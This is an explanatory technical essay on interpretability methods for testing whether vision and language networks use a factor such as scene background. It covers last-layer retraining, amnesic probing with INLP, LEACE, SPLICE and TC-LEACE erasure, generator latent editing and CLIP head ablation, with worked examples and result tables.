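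A similar experiment used activations from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to sort objects into the nine broad ImageNet classes. A final layer fitted to ordinary pictures got 92% of objects right on a black background but only 86% on random backgrounds. Fitting it to pictures with random backgrounds improved both scores. When the fitting set also included ordinary pictures, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only slightly.

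A blank background isn't always neutral. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a second, harder image below. They point out that blacking out the top half may look like evidence for a 1, which usually has fewer white pixels than a 0. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, tests cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise weighted towards coarse patterns. If the results agree across all three, the choice of blank background is unlikely to explain them.

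When the digits in the two-part training pictures always matched the label, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got the worst group wrong every time. In two of the three versions, a logistic regression on the same activations could still identify the lower image well. It did much worse in the third, where the lower image was a small photograph of a car or truck. This third result is closer to what Hermann and Lampinen found. It also shows a limit of the method, since a new final layer can only use what earlier layers have kept in a usable form.

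Earlier layers can also build the background's influence into their features for the object. Suppose a layer treats a blurred shape as a toaster because the shape is in a kitchen. The "toaster" features then depend on the kitchen, so the room still affects the answer even if the final layer gives no weight to separate kitchen features. Experiments on shape and texture suggest that a new last layer can correct only part of a bias in the earlier layers. When a picture had the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 went by shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Fitting a new last layer to pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

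Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They conclude that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the network remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

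## Can removing the information show what it does?

A researcher can test whether a network uses a factor by erasing it from one layer, running the remaining layers as usual and checking whether the output changes. This test is more direct than a probe score, but it can mislead when the factor correlates with the target label, as indoor versus outdoor does with the object. Erasing scene information then also damages object information, so the output can change even if the network never used the scene. The evidence is stronger when removing a factor improves the network's answers, as it did in one case with CLIP, because accidental damage rarely does that.

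### Removing one direction after another

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this test for language networks. They reason that a network that uses a property for its task should do the task worse without it. To erase the property they use iterative null-space projection (INLP). For indoor versus outdoor, the experimenter would fit a linear probe with weights w to a layer's activations h, then replace every h with

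h − w(w · h) / (w · w).

The experimenter first removes the part of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction w, so the probe's sum w · h is zero for every picture. A new probe may still succeed by using other directions, so the experimenter fits one to the altered activations, removes its direction, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always giving the more common answer. The later layers, with their weights unchanged, then process what is left.

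Any large change to the activations may harm a network, whatever information it removes. As a control, Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of random directions. If this does as much harm as removing the information about a property, the test gives no evidence that the network uses that property.

Researchers erased six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In this version of the test, the input included the word, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

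| Property | Probe accuracy | Always the most common answer | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
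| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions, so by this test BERT uses that information. Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could read them well. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe score and the damage from erasing it, but six properties are too few to settle the matter. Belinkov, however, cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that networks tend to make predictions consistent with the properties that are easiest to extract, as measured by description length.

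The result for grammatical relations is weak. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves just 30, whether the directions encode grammatical relations or are chosen at random. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal, so the comparison could no longer show whether BERT used the grammatical information.

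In a second control, they gave the true value of the property back to the network and retrained its later layers. This fully restored accuracy for most properties, which they take as evidence that losing the property itself had caused the drop. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other information too.

### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase a factor in one step. They proved that no linear probe can reach a lower average loss than a constant answer if the classes have the same average activations, and that some linear probe can if the averages differ. The loss here can be any that is convex in the probe's scores.

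The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. A linear probe gives each picture the scores Wh + b. Its average loss over the outdoor pictures is therefore at least the loss at their average scores, Wμ_out + b, and the same holds for the indoor pictures with μ_in. If μ_out and μ_in are equal, both groups have the same average scores, and a probe that gave every picture those scores would do at least as well.

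For the other half, start with a probe that ignores the activations and always gives "outdoor" its share p of the pictures as its probability. The gradient of the usual probe loss with respect to the weights for "outdoor" is

p(μ − μ_out),

where μ is the average over all pictures. If the class averages differ, this isn't zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

Making the averages equal is therefore enough to defeat linear probes. Of all the linear ways to do this, LEACE changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For a factor with two values it computes

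r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where c lists the covariance of each activation with the scene label, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction is a scaled version of the best linear prediction of the scene from h. Multiplying it by c gives the amount to subtract from each activation.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet the probes could still recover some part-of-speech information. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT relies on parts of speech there. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

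They also erased parts of speech from every layer of several larger language models. LEACE raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method called SAL, which also equalises the averages but makes larger changes, raised it to 3.24, so using SAL alone would have exaggerated the importance of parts of speech. LEACE may exaggerate it too. In the largest Pythia model, it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from word frequencies alone. Predicting from word frequencies requires no grammar, so part of the harm probably came from disrupting the network in other ways.

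### A network that ignores the scene

A small example shows how erasure can mislead. Suppose a layer has two activations, s, which is +1 for outdoor scenes and −1 for indoor ones, and y, which is +1 for vehicles and −1 for furniture. Each value occurs in half the images, and s and y agree in 90% of them. The later layers don't use s. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to y and output "vehicle" if the result is positive, which is right in Φ(1/0.5) = 97.7% of cases.

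The average of s times y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so c = (1, 0.8). The best linear prediction of s is s itself, and LEACE subtracts s times c:

r(s, y) = (0, y − 0.8s).

| Scene s | Object y | Share of images | Second activation after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

The outdoor average is now 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and so is the indoor one. But in the images where scene and object agree, the object signal has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, and the noise often drowns it. Accuracy falls to

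0.9 × Φ(0.4) + 0.1 × Φ(3.6) = 69.0%.

A drop of 29 points looks like strong evidence that the network used the scene, which it never did.

Neither of the two controls in *Amnesic Probing* would catch the mistake. The first removes a random direction, which in a real layer with hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the object's direction, so y would hardly change. The second gives the true scene back and retrains the later layers, which would restore accuracy completely because (y − 0.8s) + 0.8s = y.

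INLP does even worse here. Its first probe, a support vector machine trained on enough images, uses only s. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), which is what the experimenter wants. But the object predicts the scene, so a second probe is still 90% accurate, and INLP removes y as well, leaving nothing for the network to use except guessing. When scene and object are correlated, chance accuracy is the wrong criterion for success, because it means the object information has also been removed or has been mixed with the scene information.

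LEACE doesn't remove all the scene information either. The four values in the last column are all different, so a non-linear probe can recover s exactly. Even the rule "outdoor if the value is positive" is right 90% of the time. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, not accuracy. The rule's few mistakes lie far from the boundary, and the usual probe loss penalises them so heavily that the best-fitting linear probe gives the activation no weight.

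Erasure can also miss a factor that the network uses. If a layer encodes the scene only as the exclusive-or of two units, as in the earlier example, each unit averages one half for both indoor and outdoor images. The class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the output stays the same, even if the next layer computes the exclusive-or and the output depends entirely on it.

### Damage to classifiers that had no use for the factor

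In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that INLP can go wrong from its first step, even when the factor's own activations separate the classes perfectly. They assume a probe that maximises the margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples.

Suppose the hardest outdoor picture has a scene activation of +0.1 and shows a vehicle, and the hardest indoor picture has a scene activation of −0.1 and shows furniture. A probe that reads only the scene has a margin of 0.1. If the probe also gives the object a little weight, both pictures end up further from its boundary, so the probe with the largest margin uses the object even though this doesn't improve accuracy. Removing that probe's direction then mixes scene and object information, and later steps can't separate them. After enough steps, INLP can reduce the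 activations to zero.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers that had no reason to use the factor, because it had the same value in all their training examples. One classifier was trained to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the factor was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, which is chance, and did so faster when length and label were more strongly correlated. With correlated data, accuracy also fell to chance on a task about contradictions between sentences, and below 60% on two tasks about tweets. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all these classifiers used the factor.

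A classifier trained with a factor held constant might still respond when that factor changes, as in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues could check for this in the number-word task by changing sentence length. In one setting, where length and label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven steps of INLP. By then, changing the length altered the classifier's probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure. Stopping early to limit the damage would therefore have left a classifier that relied more on length than the original did. Erasure also adds a dependence on s in the example with two activations, where the network's score was y before LEACE and y − 0.8s afterwards.

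They found similar failures in adversarial removal, which trains a network while penalising it whenever a probe succeeds (a related approach reduced the traces of compression in ResNet-50). On the contradiction task, it reduced but didn't eliminate the network's reliance on negation words such as "never". It produced no significant reduction on the other three tasks.

To check any erasure method, Kumar and colleagues propose applying it to a classifier known not to use the factor and seeing whether the classifier starts to use it. LEACE, introduced a year later, avoids INLP's repeated removals but fails this check in the two-activation example.

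### Erasing the scene and sparing the object

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict affects every method that equalises the averages, not just LEACE. In the example, suppose a linear score averages +a for vehicles and −a for furniture, whatever the scene. Vehicles make up 90% of the outdoor pictures and 10% of the indoor ones, so the score averages 0.8a outdoors and −0.8a indoors. These averages are equal only if a = 0, so any linear score that still distinguishes the objects after such an erasure must vary with the scene among pictures of the same kind of object.

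Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It is one of two recent methods that try to protect information about the object while removing information about the scene. SPLICE equalises the average activations across scene classes but keeps every activation's covariance with the target label. They prove that keeping this covariance makes no difference if you retrain a linear final layer without regularization, because the new layer can compensate. It usually does matter if the later layers stay frozen, as they must when testing what a network uses.

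TC-LEACE, the method that He and colleagues propose, equalises the indoor and outdoor averages separately for vehicles and for furniture. The overall averages can still differ, because the method leaves whatever the object reveals about the scene. Applying all these methods to the example gives the following results.

| Erasure | Activations afterwards | Accuracy of the network that ignores the scene |
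|---|---|---|
| None | (s, y) | 97.7% |
| INLP | (0, 0) | 50% |
| LEACE | (0, y − 0.8s) | 69.0% |
| SPLICE | (0.8u, u), where u = (y − 0.8s) / 0.36 | 88.0% |
| TC-LEACE | (0.8y, y) | 97.7% |

Only TC-LEACE gives the right result here. It would also detect a network that does use the scene. If the later layers read s + y, TC-LEACE would change their score to 1.8y. The change would be small where scene and object agree, but where they disagree the score would go from 0 to 1.8 or −1.8.

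He and colleagues designed TC-LEACE to protect privacy when hospitals share image encoder activations. In one test on 19,237 chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The table shows results for an encoder trained on chest X-rays, scored by AUC, a ranking measure on which guessing gets 0.5.

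| Erasure | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Collapsed lung, non-linear classifier | Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

LEACE greatly worsened the linear classifier for the diagnosis but had little effect on the non-linear one, so most of the diagnostic information was still there in another form. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's drop in performance. The two methods hid the tube about equally well, but neither hid it very well.

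The researchers also erased facial attributes from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and another general encoder. They tested 85 pairs, each made up of a task and an attribute to hide. After LEACE, linear probes on new pictures had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small non-linear probes still reached 0.86 to 0.90. TC-LEACE helped mainly where the task and the attribute were strongly correlated. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

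These experiments trained new classifiers on the erased activations, so they don't show that TC-LEACE would make amnesic probing reliable. TC-LEACE may also be hard to apply to an ImageNet classifier. It can remove one direction for each target label, which could mean 1000 of ResNet-50's 2048 pooled dimensions, and it needs indoor and outdoor pictures of every category to find those directions.

### Editing generated scenes

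Image generators allow a different test, because researchers can change their internal numbers and look at the resulting picture. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) studied networks that turn a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into a realistic picture G(z). They used separate generators for bedrooms, living rooms, kitchens, restaurants, bridges, churches and towers, and one for a mixture of indoor scenes.

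They first generated many pictures and had existing classifiers score each one for attributes such as indoor lighting or wood. For each attribute i, they fitted a linear boundary that separated the latent codes of pictures with the attribute from those without it. Up to this point the method is ordinary probing. They then moved each code two units along n_i, the direction at right angles to the boundary, generated the picture again and scored it again:

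Δs_i = average of max(F_i(G(z + 2n_i)) − F_i(G(z)), 0),

where F_i is the classifier's score for attribute i. A high value means that moving the code tends to add the attribute to the picture.

The second step is necessary because a classifier will score any picture for any attribute, including ones that never vary in a given generator. For instance, bedrooms are always enclosed, and bridges never have indoor lighting. Ranking the attributes by Δs_i identifies those the generator can change. In generators that receive a latent code at every layer, Yang and colleagues found that early layers mostly control scene layout, middle layers the objects, and late layers the lighting and colours.

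The test adds an attribute instead of erasing it, so the generator still gets a fairly normal code, and the effect is visible in the picture. But the formula counts increases and ignores decreases. If a step raised the score by 0.1 for half the pictures and lowered it by 0.1 for the other half, Δs_i would be 0.05, although the average change was zero. Interpreting Δs_i fairly therefore requires comparing it with the score for a random direction. The boundary may also follow something correlated with the attribute, such as windows instead of natural light. None of these generators was trained on both indoor and outdoor scenes, so the experiment tests control over lighting or layout within one setting, not the difference between indoor and outdoor.

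### Removing CLIP's background heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, removed parts of a network rather than directions. They used versions of CLIP that divide a picture into patches. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and collect information from the patches. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the final vector for a picture is a sum of contributions from individual heads and other parts.

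To measure a part's direct effect, the researchers replaced its contribution with its average over many pictures. Doing this for all the parts outside the attention layers lowered one version's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

They then looked for the role of each head in those layers. CLIP represents text and pictures in the same space, so an algorithm could search a large pool of sentences for those that best explained how a head's output varied between pictures. Some heads mainly tracked colours, shapes or numbers of things. They labelled another head "Locations". Its sentences included "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior", so part of what it tracks is close to the indoor versus outdoor distinction.

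On the Waterbirds pictures, removing the heads associated with the background raised CLIP's accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background from 48% to 73%. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a gain, so the heads had evidently been passing on information that pushed CLIP towards the wrong bird.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025), however, sorts head outputs on the same pictures into three sets, one for the bird, one for the background and one for a mixture of the two. Removing a mixed head would change the information available to CLIP about both the bird and the background.

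Removing heads also differs from erasing a factor, because other heads may still carry information about the background. The gain on Waterbirds is evidence that CLIP used information from the removed heads. If removing them had changed nothing, CLIP might still have been using background information from other parts of the network.
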